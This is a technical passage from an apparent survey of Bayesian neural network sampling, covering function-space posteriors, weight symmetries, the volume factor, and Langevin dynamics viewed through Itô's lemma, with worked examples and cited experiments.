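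### A fine-tuned language model

Duffield and colleagues applied parallel SGHMC to Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights. They used ten chains to fine-tune only the last attention layer, which has 218 million weights, on science textbooks. The test set was 100 scientific statements in English with the last word missing. The same statements in Samoan served as unfamiliar inputs.

As a detection score they used the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions,

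$$\mathbb{H}\!\left[\tfrac{1}{S}\sum_s p(y \mid x, w^{(s)})\right] - \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \mathbb{H}\!\left[p(y \mid x, w^{(s)})\right].$$

If every sample gives two outcomes a probability of 0.5 each, both terms are 0.69 and the score is zero. If half the samples give one outcome a probability of 1 and the other half give the other outcome a probability of 1, the second term is zero and the score is 0.69. The score isolates model uncertainty. This matters for language because many sentences have several good continuations, even when the model has learned the subject well.

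This score separated Samoan from English with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the total entropy of the SGHMC ensemble and 0.80 for the total entropy of a single network fine-tuned with SGD. SGHMC had a higher loss than SGD on the English statements (4.4 versus 4.20), so the sampled ensemble typically gave the correct next token about 18% less probability.

The SGD baseline was a single network, so unlike ten SGD runs, it gave no disagreement between networks to measure. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of sampling from the benefit of having ten networks. Duffield and colleagues note that the SGHMC noise becomes very small with large datasets, which makes an ordinary deep ensemble close to parallel SGHMC. A single long SGHMC chain did not improve the estimate of model uncertainty, and they suspect that it stayed near one peak of the posterior.

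## The posterior over functions

Each sampled set of weights defines a function. The full-batch HMC chains agreed much better on predictions than on some individual weights, which raises the question of what distribution the sampled functions follow.

### Drawing functions by drawing weights

Let $T$ map a weight vector $w$ to the function $f(\cdot\,; w)$ that the network computes. The pushforward of a distribution over weights is the distribution of $T(w)$ when $w$ is drawn from it. The probability of a set $A$ of functions is the total probability of the weights whose function lies in $A$. The pushforward of the weight prior is the implied functional prior, written $\pi$ here. Choosing a Gaussian weight prior and an architecture determines $\pi$, though the modeller usually doesn't know what $\pi$ looks like.

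A function posterior is what Bayes' rule gives for a prior over functions. For the implied functional prior it is

$$P(f \in A \mid D) = \frac{1}{p(D)} \int_A p(D \mid f)\, \pi(df).$$

Drawing $w$ from the weight posterior and computing its function gives a draw from exactly this distribution:

$$\int_{T(w) \in A} p(w \mid D)\, dw = \frac{1}{p(D)} \int_{T(w) \in A} p(D \mid T(w))\, p(w)\, dw = \frac{1}{p(D)} \int_A p(D \mid f)\, \pi(df).$$

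The first step is Bayes' rule, together with the fact that the likelihood depends on the weights only through the function. The second is the definition of the pushforward, since averaging a quantity that depends only on $T(w)$ over random weights is the same as averaging it over random functions. Taking $A$ to be the set of all functions shows that $p(D)$ is the same number in both descriptions. The same substitution works for predictions, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *On Equivalences between Weight and Function-Space Langevin Dynamics*, point out:

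$$\int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw = \int p(y \mid f(x))\, P(df \mid D).$$

The predictive average is therefore the same over weights and over functions. The proof works for any number of weights and doesn't need the map from weights to functions to be one-to-one or differentiable.

A small example shows that the posterior over functions can be computed from either the weight posterior or the functional prior. Let $w$ be $-1$, $0$ or $1$ with equal prior probability, and let the function be the number $f = w^2$. Suppose the data have likelihood 0.3 if $f = 1$ and 0.4 if $f = 0$. The posterior probabilities of the three weights are then 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and adding up the weights that give each function puts 0.6 on $f = 1$ and 0.4 on $f = 0$. The implied functional prior puts $2/3$ on $f = 1$ and $1/3$ on $f = 0$, and applying Bayes' rule to it gives the same 0.6 and 0.4. The most likely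 function is $f = 1$ even though the most likely weight is $w = 0$, because the probabilities of $w = -1$ and $w = 1$ add.

This equality holds between complete distributions in one model. Placing a prior directly on functions, usually a Gaussian process, gives a different model and so a different function posterior, unless some weight prior implies that Gaussian process. Two samplers with the same target can also take different paths and mix at different speeds, and finite steps and minibatch noise bias them differently. Even with one model and a perfect sampler, the weights with the highest posterior density generally do not give the function with the highest posterior density, which matters when choosing a single best network instead of averaging.

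### Why the peaks differ

Let a model have one weight $w$ with a standard normal distribution and one output $f = e^w$. A density is probability per unit of length, and the map stretches some lengths more than others. An interval of width 0.01 around $w = 0$ becomes an interval of width 0.01 around $f = 1$, but the same width around $w = -1$ shrinks to 0.0037 around $f = 0.37$. Its probability is packed into less space, so the density goes up. In general

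$$p_f(f) = \frac{p_w(w)}{|df/dw|} = \frac{1}{f\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\log f)^2}{2}\right).$$

Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives $\log f = -1$. The most likely weight, $w = 0$, gives $f = 1$, while the most likely function value is $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. The mean of $f$ is $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$ and its median is 1, whether computed from the density over weights or over function values. The most likely function value is therefore further from the mean than the function value at the most likely weight.

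Drawing samples of $w$ and computing $e^w$ gives samples from $p_f$ without any explicit use of the derivative. A sampler that moves $f$ directly must account for the derivative, so its potential energy is $(\log f)^2/2 + \log f$. Without the second term, the sampler targets $\exp(-(\log f)^2/2)$, which corresponds to $w$ having mean 1 instead of 0 and raises the mean of $f$ to 4.48.

The same correction appears in Wolpert (1993), *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights*. He argued that practitioners care about the function, not the weights, so training should look for the most likely function. In one of his examples, where the output is $\tanh(w)$, the correction pushes the weight away from zero, and with very little data and no weight penalty the corrected training objective has no minimum. With a standard normal weight, the most likely weight gives an output of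 0, but the density of the output peaks at about $\pm 0.96$, where tanh flattens out and maps a wide range of weights to a narrow range of outputs.

Wolpert shows why the correction cannot be moved into the prior, even though it does not depend on the labels. Multiplying the weight prior by the derivative makes ordinary training return the most likely function, but under a different prior, which also changes the predictive average. In the exponential example, the new prior on $w$ has mean 1, which repeats the programmer's mistake above.

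A peak also moves when the weights are reparameterized. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) shows that replacing a weight $\theta$ by $\theta' = (\theta - \theta_0)^3$ puts an infinite density at $\theta_0$, whatever the data, because the derivative of the cube is zero there. The probabilistic model and its predictive average stay the same, but the choice of $\theta_0$ can make any weight the "most likely" one. The most likely function does not depend on how the weights are parameterized, but it does depend on how functions are measured. In the example, the density of $\log f$ peaks at $f = 1$ again.

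### The volume factor

A real network has many weights and many outputs. Fix a finite set of measurement points, and let $f$ now stand for the vector of all the network's outputs there, $m$ numbers in total. With $d$ weights, the Jacobian $J(w)$ is an $m \times d$ matrix. A density for $f$ exists only relative to such a finite list, because a space of functions with infinitely many dimensions has no ordinary notion of volume. (The pushforward itself has no such difficulty.)

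When $m = d$ and the map is one-to-one, the determinant of the Jacobian takes the place of the derivative:

$$p_f(f(w)) = \frac{p_w(w)}{|\det J(w)|}.$$

If $k$ different weight vectors give the same function with the same density and the same $|\det J|$, as happens when reordering hidden units is the only way to change the weights without changing the function, the right side gains a factor of $k$. When $m > d$, the outputs lie on a $d$-dimensional surface in the $m$-dimensional space, and the density on that surface is $p_w(w)/\sqrt{\det(J^\top J)}$. This density is per unit of surface area, as *Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows* (2023) stresses for generative models, and is not defined off the surface.

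When $m < d$, whole surfaces of weights give the same outputs, and the density has to collect all of them. The coarea formula, a standard result of geometry that *Determinism of Randomness* (2025) writes out in a study of image generators, does this:

$$V(f) = \int_{\{w \,:\, f(w) = f\}} \frac{p(w)}{\sqrt{\det\!\left(J(w) J(w)^\top\right)}}\; dS(w).$$

Here $dS$ is an element of area on the set of weights that give $f$. The square root converts that area into volume, because weights whose outputs fall within a small range around $f$ form a layer around the set that is thicker where the outputs respond less to the weights. The volume factor $V(f)$ is the weighted amount of weight space that maps to $f$, and also the density of the implied functional prior. If the measurement points include the training inputs, the function posterior has density $p(D \mid f)\,V(f)/p(D)$.

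Wolpert considered the case $m < d$ rare because he counted the outputs at every possible input. When $m$ counts only the outputs at a chosen set of measurement points, $m < d$ is the usual case. A ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights and ten outputs would need more than 1.1 million measurement points for $m$ to reach $d$.

Segert and Wycoff (2025), in *A Probabilistic Basis for Low-Rank Matrix Learning*, work out the smallest example, $f = ab$ with two standard normal weights. The Jacobian is $(b, a)$, the square root is $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, and the weights that give $f$ form a hyperbola. Writing its points as $a = \sqrt{f}/t$ and $b = \sqrt{f}\,t$ for positive $f$, and doubling for the branch where both weights are negative, their integral simplifies to

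$$V(f) = \frac{1}{\pi} \int_0^\infty e^{-f(t^2 + t^{-2})/2}\; \frac{dt}{t}.$$

This is a Bessel function, $K_0(|f|)/\pi$. It is infinite at $f = 0$, 0.77 at $f = 0.1$ and 0.13 at $f = 1$. A normal distribution with the same variance has density 0.40 at $f = 0.1$ and 0.24 at $f = 1$. Two layers of plain Gaussian weights therefore imply a prior with much more density on functions near zero, and heavier tails, than a normal distribution.

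The formula for $V$ works for any density over weights, not just the prior. If that density is constant over all the weights that give $f$, it factors out of the integral and leaves the plain volume of weight space. For $f = ab$ this volume is $\int dt/t$, which is infinite, so a sampler whose weight density depends only on the function may have no distribution to converge to.

Some functions can occupy much more weight space than others. For networks of $N$ linear layers, which compute $f(x) = Xx$ with $X = W_N \cdots W_1$, Menon and Yu (2025), in *An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network*, calculate the exact surface volume of the balanced weights that give a matrix $X$. Weights are balanced when $W_{p+1}^\top W_{p+1} = W_p W_p^\top$ for every pair of neighbouring layers, a condition that training by gradient flow preserves. With two layers and $2 \times 2$ matrices, the volume is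 a constant times $\sqrt{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2}$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the singular values of $X$. A matrix with singular values 5 and 4 therefore has three times the volume of one whose singular values add up to 1. In the full $V(f)$, the Gaussian prior and the Jacobian factor work against this increase because both favour small weights.

### Symmetries of the weights

Many of the weights on these surfaces are related by simple symmetries. A permutation symmetry reorders the units of a hidden layer together with their connections, which gives a finite number of separate copies. ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, z)$, also have a scaling symmetry, since multiplying a unit's incoming weights by $c > 0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the function unchanged. Varying $c$ traces a continuous curve, like one branch of the hyperbola $ab = f$.

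Under a Gaussian prior with equal variances, all reordered copies of a network have the same posterior density, because reordering does not change the sum of squared weights. Rescaling changes that sum, and with it the density. For example, the pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0.5)$ have the same product, but with unit variances the second has only about a third of the prior density. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a preference for balanced weights, where a unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal size. The rescaled weights still give the same function, but the posterior is densest around the balanced point.

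In a toy experiment with two hidden units and 10,000 trained networks, *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) found the main peak duplicated by permutation, as expected. According to *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024), Wiese and colleagues proved in 2023 that samples from a few of these copies are enough for the exact predictive distribution. This does not extend to peaks that compute different functions. Researchers have also tried to remove the copies, for example by forcing the units' biases into increasing order or by fixing some of the weights.

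A network with more units than it needs can also represent the same function with different weights, because several units can together compute the output of one. For example, a ReLU unit with incoming and outgoing weight 1 can be replaced by two units, one with both weights $\sqrt{0.3}$ and the other with both weights $\sqrt{0.7}$. Their outputs add up to the original, and the sum of squared weights is still 2. Splits like this therefore all have the same likelihood and the same density under a Gaussian prior.

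The weights can stay uncertain even when the data determine the function. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) considers a network with one hidden layer of $M$ units, none of them redundant, and unlimited data. The posterior over weights becomes an equal mixture of $M!$ points, which are the same weight vector with its hidden units reordered. The weights have a large variance under this mixture even though every point gives the same function. Kobialka and colleagues find something similar in a linear network $f(x) = \sum_m w_{1,m} w_{2,m}\,x$. Even when the data fix the slope $\beta$ exactly, each weight keeps nearly its prior variance, and the covariance between the two weights of a unit is only $\beta/M$.

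Rügamer proposes counting this leftover spread as part of model uncertainty. That is reasonable for interpreting individual weights, but it would be misleading for prediction, since no prediction depends on the spread and no amount of data removes it.

### Most likely functions against most likely weights

Qiu and colleagues carried Wolpert's proposal over to modern networks. They maximise

$$\log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \det \mathcal{J}(w), \qquad \mathcal{J}(w) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(w; x)^\top J(w; x)\right],$$

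where $J(w; x)$ is the Jacobian at a single input $x$ and the expectation runs over a distribution of inputs that the modeller chooses. This is the $m > d$ formula with the list of measurement points replaced by a distribution. The last term favours weights whose small changes barely affect the outputs, so it leads to flat regions of the loss.

Their opening example is a regression curve made of two Gaussian bumps with heights $e^{\theta_L}$ and $e^{\theta_R}$. The data fix the left height but leave the right one uncertain, and the most likely $\theta_R$ gives a visibly different curve from the most likely function. Which curve is closer to the predictive average depends on the prior. The most likely weights came closer when the prior on the weights had a standard deviation of 1.2, while the most likely function came closer under much wider priors, because those priors put much of their mass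 on heights near zero and the data rule out the very large heights.

In a second test, the model was a sum of sines and cosines with coefficients $\tanh(\theta_i)$, and the prior and noise level matched the process that generated the data. The most likely function had lower test error than the most likely weights across a wide range of sample sizes. But it underfit badly when the assumed noise was ten times too high, while ordinary training hardly changed. Its error also rose when the inputs were chosen from too narrow an interval.

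For neural networks the objective has a worse problem. Two theorems describe when it breaks down:

- $\mathcal{J}(w)$ is singular exactly when the derivatives of the function with respect to the individual weights are linearly dependent, as functions of the input.
- If a matrix $S \neq I$ is a symmetry, so that $f(\cdot\,; w) = f(\cdot\,; Sw)$ for all $w$, then $\mathcal{J}$ is singular at every weight vector that $S$ leaves in place.

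The second claim follows from differentiating the symmetry, which gives $J(w) = J(Sw)\,S$. At a point with $Sw^* = w^*$ this becomes $J(w^*)(I - S) = 0$, so some direction in weight space has no first-order effect on the outputs, and the determinant is zero. The density over functions is then infinite, regardless of the data. For a permutation, these points are the networks with two identical hidden units, where raising an incoming weight of one unit and lowering the same weight of the other by an equal small amount leaves the outputs unchanged to first order. Almost every neural network has such points, so the objective has useless optima for nearly all of them. Scaling symmetries make $\mathcal{J}$ singular at every $w$, and Qiu and colleagues deal with them by leaving out the zero eigenvalues.

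Wolpert had noticed these singular weights thirty years earlier and viewed them more favourably, as an argument for pruning units and sharing weights, provided that the prior shrinks fast enough near them. They are much less of a problem for a sampler than for an optimiser. An optimiser goes straight to a point of infinite density, whereas a sampler visits the region around it in proportion to that region's probability, which can be small. In the example $f = ab$, the density is infinite at zero, but only 3.6% of samples fall within 0.01 of it.

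Qiu and colleagues add a constant $\epsilon$ to the eigenvalues of $\mathcal{J}$, which keeps the determinant away from zero. For large $\epsilon$, the correction reduces to a penalty proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues. They estimate this penalty by adding a little noise to the weights and measuring how much the outputs change at the chosen inputs, which takes only forward passes. The penalty is a rough substitute because the exact correction depends on the product of the eigenvalues. Eigenvalues of 2 and 2 have almost the same sum as 4 and 0.01, but their product is a hundred times larger.

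They tested it on image classifiers (ResNet-18), with inputs from three sources. For CIFAR-10 the external images came from CIFAR-100, and for Fashion-MNIST they were Japanese characters. The calibration errors, averaged over five runs, were:

| Inputs for the penalty | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| White noise | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Training images | 2.6% | 4.3% |
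| External images | 1.4% | 4.1% |

Only one of the six settings improved calibration, and it used unlabelled photographs similar to the test images, which ordinary training did not have. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of ordinary training in every setting. On a newer test set for the same ten classes, Qiu and colleagues found that the correction lowered calibration error from 6.2% to 4.1%, with accuracy unchanged at 89.2%. For a pre-trained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, calibration error fell from 2.6% to 2.1%. None of these comparisons includes temperature scaling, and all use a single network, so they don't measure the effect on the predictive average. Qiu and colleagues expect the correction to help mainly when the prior is well motivated, and they saw little reason to expect a gain with a plain Gaussian prior on the weights of an image classifier.

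## How a weight-space sampler moves through function space

Each step of a weight sampler also changes the network's function, so a chain of weights traces a path through function space. Once the chain has converged, the functions along this path are distributed according to the function posterior. The equation for the path shows how fast and in which directions the function moves, and whether surplus weights slow it down. Deriving this equation requires a version of the chain rule for random motion.

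### Itô's lemma

Suppose a weight at 1 moves to 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Its average stays at 1, but its square becomes 1.21 or 0.81, which average 1.01. The ordinary chain rule multiplies the slope by the average step, which is zero, and so gives no change. The extra 0.01 is half the second derivative times the squared step. In smooth motion this term is negligible, because a step over a short time $dt$ is proportional to $dt$ and its square to $dt^2$. Brownian steps are proportional to $\sqrt{dt}$, so their squares are proportional to $dt$, like the drift, and the term remains however short the steps are.

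Itô's lemma, which the mathematician Kiyosi Itô proved, adds this term to the chain rule. If $dw = \mu\,dt + \sigma\,dB$ and $g(w)$ is twice differentiable, then

$$dg = \left(\nabla g^\top \mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left[\sigma^\top H_g\,\sigma\right]\right)dt + \nabla g^\top \sigma\,dB,$$

where $H_g$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $g$. Langevin dynamics has $\sigma = \sqrt{2}\,I$, and the extra term becomes the Laplacian $\Delta g = \sum_j \partial^2 g / \partial w_j^2$.

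Applying the lemma to the potential energy $U$ gives a drift of $-\lVert \nabla U \rVert^2 + \Delta U$. The gradient lowers the energy, and the noise raises it wherever the Laplacian is positive. At stationarity the two effects balance on average. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) applies the lemma to the training loss in the same way to help bound the expected loss of networks trained with Langevin noise.

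### The equation for the function

Let $f$ be the vector of the network's outputs at a finite set of inputs that includes the training inputs, and let $\ell(f) = -\log p(D \mid f)$. The potential energy is $U(w) = \ell(f(w)) - \log p(w)$, and the gradient of its likelihood part is $J^\top \nabla_f \ell$. Putting the Langevin equation into Itô's lemma gives

$$df = \left[-JJ^\top \nabla_f \ell(f) + J\,\nabla_w \log p(w) + \Delta f\right]dt + \sqrt{2}\,J\,dB.$$

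The matrix $JJ^\top$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced to describe ordinary training. For a network with one output, its entry for two inputs is

$$\Theta(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_j}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w_j},$$

and it measures how far a push on the output at $x'$ carries the output at $x$. For the straight line $f(x) = w_1 + w_2 x$ the kernel is $1 + xx'$. A training example at $x' = 2$ that raises the output there by 5 units also raises it by 3 units at $x = 1$, leaves it alone at $x = -0.5$ and lowers it by 1 unit at $x = -1$.

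The noise follows the same pattern. Over a short time $\epsilon$, it changes the outputs by a random vector with covariance $2\epsilon JJ^\top$. In the straight-line example, the output change has variance $2\epsilon$ at $x = 0$ and $20\epsilon$ at $x = 3$, although both weights receive equal noise. Weight noise therefore moves the function most where the outputs are most sensitive to the weights, and it moves outputs together if they depend on the same weights.

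Leaving out the Laplacian changes the distribution. Take the one-weight model $f = e^w$ with a standard normal prior and no data. Here $J = f$ and $\Delta f = f$, so

$$df = (-f \log f + f)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,f\,dB.$$

The stationary mean of $f$ is 1.65, which is correct. Without the term $+f$, which the ordinary chain rule omits, the weight has a stationary mean of $-1$ instead of 0, and the mean of $f$ falls to 0.61.

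In a ReLU network the output is piecewise linear in each single weight, so the Laplacian is zero except at the kinks, where the noise still contributes. For example, if $w$ is Brownian motion started at zero, the average of $\max(0, w)$ keeps rising, even though the second derivative is zero except at $w = 0$.

### Whether the function has dynamics of its own

The right side of the equation for $f$ depends on $w$, and different weights can give the same $f$, so knowing the current function is not enough to predict how it will move. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) uses the small network $f(x) = w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$, where the weights $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0.5)$ compute the same function. For positive $x$ the kernel $\Theta(x, x)$ is $(w_1^2 + w_2^2)\,x^2$, which is $2x^2$ at the first pair and $4.25x^2$ at the second, so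 the noise has more than twice the variance at the second pair.

*A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies training with random label noise. This noise reaches the weights through $J^\top$, so the Itô term differs from the Laplacian above. The function and the kernel $JJ^\top$ together still do not determine this term, because two weight vectors can share both and have different Itô terms. The paper therefore averages the term over all the weight vectors that share a function and a kernel. The averaged equation reproduces the distribution of the training error at each moment, but not its individual paths. The averaging also contributes to the stationary density. Its contribution acts as a count of the weight vectors that realise each function, similar to the volume factor $V(f)$, but weighted by how often training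 visits them.

A converged sampler draws from the function posterior whether or not $f$ obeys an equation of its own. But if $f$ does obey one, the known convergence results for such equations apply directly to functions and don't depend on the number of weights.

### The linear case

Wang and colleagues worked out when this happens and found that the resulting equation is a Riemannian Langevin dynamics over functions. In such dynamics, the noise depends on position, and the inverse of the noise matrix $D$ defines the distance between neighbouring points. Here $D = JJ^\top$, so two functions are close if a small change in the weights turns one into the other.

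The simplest case is a model that is linear in its weights, $f = Aw$, with a standard normal prior. The Jacobian is the constant matrix $A$, the Laplacian is zero, and the prior term is $-Aw = -f$. With $K = AA^\top$,

$$df = \left[-K\,\nabla_f \ell(f) - f\right]dt + \sqrt{2}\,A\,dB.$$

The weights have disappeared from the drift. If $A$ has linearly independent rows, the implied functional prior is Gaussian with covariance $K$, and $-f$ is $K$ times the gradient of its log density. The equation can then take the form

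$$df = -K\,\nabla_f\!\left[\ell(f) + \tfrac{1}{2} f^\top K^{-1} f\right]dt + \sqrt{2K}\,dB,$$

because $\sqrt{2}\,A\,dB$ and $\sqrt{2K}\,dB$ have the same covariance. The bracket is the potential energy of the function posterior, and a constant $D = K$ multiplies its gradient and sets the noise, as the recipe of Ma and colleagues requires.

Nothing in this derivation limits the number of weights. If there are more weights than outputs, split $w$ into a part that $A$ maps to zero and a part at right angles to it. The likelihood gradient is $A^\top \nabla_f \ell$, which has no component along the part that $A$ maps to zero. That part never feels the data. It follows

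$$dw_\perp = -w_\perp\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB_\perp$$

and samples its prior forever, without any influence on $f$. For example, the model $f = (w_1 + \dots + w_d)/\sqrt{d}$ has $K = 1$ for every $d$, so $f$ obeys exactly the same equation with one weight as with a million.

Surplus weights can still cause other problems. A Metropolis–Hastings test adds up the energy errors of all the weights, including those that do not affect $f$, so a corrected sampler needs smaller steps as $d$ grows. Roy and colleagues trace a failure of the Laplace approximation to the surplus directions, where the approximation keeps the full spread of the prior. This is harmless in a linear model. In a real network, however, the sets of weights that share a function are curved, so a straight line along a surplus direction soon leaves them, and the sampled networks fit the training data badly. Langevin dynamics recomputes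 the gradient at every step, so it pulls the weights back when they drift off such a set.

Jacot and colleagues proved that the neural tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network stays constant during training, as it would in a linear model, so Wang and colleagues say that the linear case formally includes such networks. The inclusion is only formal because gradient training barely changes the individual weights of a very wide network, while Langevin noise moves each one across its whole prior. A linear model with a standard normal prior has the tangent kernel $JJ^\top$ as the prior covariance of its outputs. For one hidden ReLU layer without biases, Jacot and colleagues' formulas give a tangent kernel $\Theta(x, x)$ that is twice the prior variance of the output, so treating the network as linear would double that variance. The linear case is exact for wide networks only if every layer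 but the last is fixed.

### Nonlinear networks

Wang and colleagues prove the equivalence for nonlinear models under either of two conditions, one of which is that the map from weights to functions is differentiable and one-to-one. The proof uses the weights as coordinates for the functions. The distance between functions is then the ordinary distance between weights, so the Riemannian equation becomes the plain Langevin equation. The prior terms agree because the density of functions, per unit of volume under this distance, equals the density of the weights.

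The other condition allows several weight vectors to give the same function, as long as the map from weights to functions is one-to-one in a small neighbourhood of each. All of these weight vectors must define the same distances around the shared function, and both the weight prior and the functional prior must have constant density. ReLU networks with freely varying weights satisfy neither condition, because each function comes from a curve of weight vectors.

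A network with permutation symmetry needs a separate argument. Wang and colleagues take $f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sin(w_i x)$ with positive weights, which is a two-layer network whose second layer stays fixed. Two weight vectors give the same function only if one is a reordering of the other. The possible orderings divide weight space into $d!$ wedge-shaped regions, and within each region the map is one-to-one. The kernel is

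$$\Theta(x, x') = xx' \sum_i \cos(w_i x)\cos(w_i x'),$$

which changes as the weights move, so the example goes beyond the linear case. It does not depend on the order of the weights, so all the regions define the same distances between functions.

Suppose a chain on two weights crosses from one region to another by stepping from $(1.0, 1.1)$ to $(1.12, 1.05)$, which reverses the order of the weights. Sorting them gives $(1.05, 1.12)$, which computes the same function and lies back in the original region, at the reflection of the new point across the boundary $w_1 = w_2$. Reordering the weights has the same effect on an update as reordering the noise, and reordered Gaussian noise is still Gaussian noise. The sorted chain is therefore itself a Langevin chain with reflecting boundaries, and crossing between copies neither speeds up nor slows down its movement through function space.

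The proof requires that the prior treat all the weights alike and vanish quickly near zero, and that the noise be bounded. Wang and colleagues also assume that no single step swaps more than two weights.

### Where repulsion fails and noise works

Particle-based variational inference also represents a posterior by several weight vectors, called particles. It moves them all at the same time and replaces the noise with a deterministic force that pushes nearby particles apart. Wang and colleagues constructed an example where this method fails and Langevin dynamics works.

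In one model, only the fractional part of each weight matters, so 0.3, 1.3 and 1,000,000.3 give the same function. The functions form a torus, a space that closes on itself in every direction. With a flat prior, the weights spread without limit under Langevin dynamics and never reach a stationary distribution. But the fractional parts stay in a bounded space, and their distribution converges to the function posterior exponentially fast.

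If every particle sits at the most likely function, but with whole-number offsets so large that the particles are extremely far apart, the posterior gradient is zero at each one and the repulsion is almost zero. The particles stay where they are and all represent the same function, however many there are. This example is contrived and does not show that a practical run would end up this way, but it exposes a real weakness, because the repulsion depends on distances between weights and distant weights can compute the same function. Noise does not have this weakness, since it displaces every copy of a function in the same way.

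### A simulation with ordinary networks

These proofs do not cover ordinary feed-forward networks, so Wang and colleagues tested them by simulation on a one-dimensional regression problem. The networks had two or three layers, with hidden widths from 20 to 500. The three-layer networks had from 481 to 252,001 weights. The sampler was full-data Langevin dynamics with the Metropolis–Hastings correction, and its step size was inversely proportional to the width so that the function moved by similar amounts in every network.

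With seven training points, they plotted the 80% intervals of the predictions at step counts from 25 to 102,375, and the intervals settled at a similar rate in narrow and wide networks. For a numerical comparison, they ran 1,000 chains on three training points and took the function's values at those points and at one test input. They used a kernel Stein discrepancy, which needs only the gradient of the target's log density, to measure how far the joint distribution of these four values was from the function posterior. The discrepancy fell at a similar rate for two-layer networks of width 20, 50 and 500 and for three-layer networks of width 20, 50 and 200.

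The evidence is suggestive but limited. The prior over function values has no formula, so Wang and colleagues estimated the gradient of its log density from five million prior samples. They then had to apply the estimate to posterior samples, which lie in regions where the prior puts few points, so they stopped at three training points. The discrepancy covers only four function values, and the chains had neither minibatch noise nor a realistic amount of data. The comparison also gives each network the same number of steps, although each step takes far more computation for the widest network. The HMC chains on a much larger network, which agreed better on predictions than on some weights, are consistent with this evidence.

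### Very wide networks

Sampling in weight space can even become easier as a network grows. Hron, Novak and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*, start from a network with a linear last layer, a standard normal prior and Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$. Given all the other weights, the posterior of the last layer's weights $v$ is exactly Gaussian. If $\Psi$ holds the scaled outputs of the last hidden layer, one row per training example, its covariance and mean are

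$$\Sigma = \left(I + \Psi^\top \Psi / s^2\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \Sigma\,\Psi^\top y / s^2.$$

Hron and colleagues therefore sample $\phi = \Sigma^{-1/2}(v - \mu)$ instead of $v$ and leave the other layers unchanged. At any width, $\phi$ has a standard normal posterior. The data now affect the posterior over the lower layers only through the matrix $\Psi\Psi^\top$, which tends to a constant as the layers widen. In the limit, the data give no information about the lower layers, and the whole reparametrised posterior becomes a standard normal distribution.

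In one illustration, a linear model with two weights is fitted to one data point at $(0.9, 0.5)$ with noise variance 0.1. The posterior variance is 0.086 along the direction of that point and 1 perpendicular to it. The new coordinates stretch the narrow direction by a factor of 3.4, so it no longer limits the sampler to short steps.

Pezzetti, Favaro and Peluchetti (2025), in *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks*, sample the same reparametrised posterior with the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson algorithm, which proposes

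$$\theta' = \sqrt{1 - \beta^2}\;\theta + \beta\,\xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

for the full vector $\theta$ of reparametrised weights. If $\theta$ is standard normal, so is $\theta'$, because the variances add to $(1 - \beta^2) + \beta^2 = 1$. The Metropolis–Hastings test then only has to correct for the difference between the target and a standard normal. As the network widens that difference disappears, and Pezzetti and colleagues prove that the acceptance probability approaches 1 without any tuning of $\beta$. They prove the same for a version that adds the gradient. On an exactly normal target, $\beta = 1$ would give an independent sample at every step.

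A high acceptance rate means little by itself, since any sampler can achieve one by taking tiny steps. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same algorithm on the original weights with $\beta = 0.002$ and accepts about 48% of proposals at depth 5 and 27% at depth 10. At that step size, a weight's correlation with its starting value would take 500,000 steps to fall to 37%, even if the chain accepted every proposal. Pezzetti and colleagues' result is stronger because it holds at a fixed step size.

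But the guarantee is strongest in the infinite-width limit, where sampling is least necessary. With Gaussian noise on the labels, the function posterior in that limit is a Gaussian process, and its exact predictions can be computed by solving one linear system with as many unknowns as training examples.

Hron and colleagues ran experiments further from that limit. They measured effective sample size, the number of independent samples that a correlated chain is worth. With 256 images and three hidden layers of 1,024 units, the new coordinates increased it by a factor of 50. With 40,960 images, 40 times the width, the average gain was still a factor of about 10, and each step took at most 50% more computation. A residual image network gained at least a factor of 10 with about 1,000 images but nothing with about 10,000. Hron and colleagues suggest that the dataset was too large for the width,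 or that neither chain was close to converging after three million steps.

Changing the prior is another way to keep the sampler stable at large width. Carter and Sell (2025), in *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks*, use priors in which the variance of the weight between unit $j$ and unit $i$ shrinks as $(ij)^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$. At $\alpha = 2$, the weight between the tenth units of two adjacent layers has one ten-thousandth of the variance of the weight between their first units. Reordered copies of a network no longer have equal prior density, which reduces the number of competing peaks. But the new prior also changes the function posterior, so any gain in mixing comes with new assumptions about the function.

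### What a functional sampler has to offer

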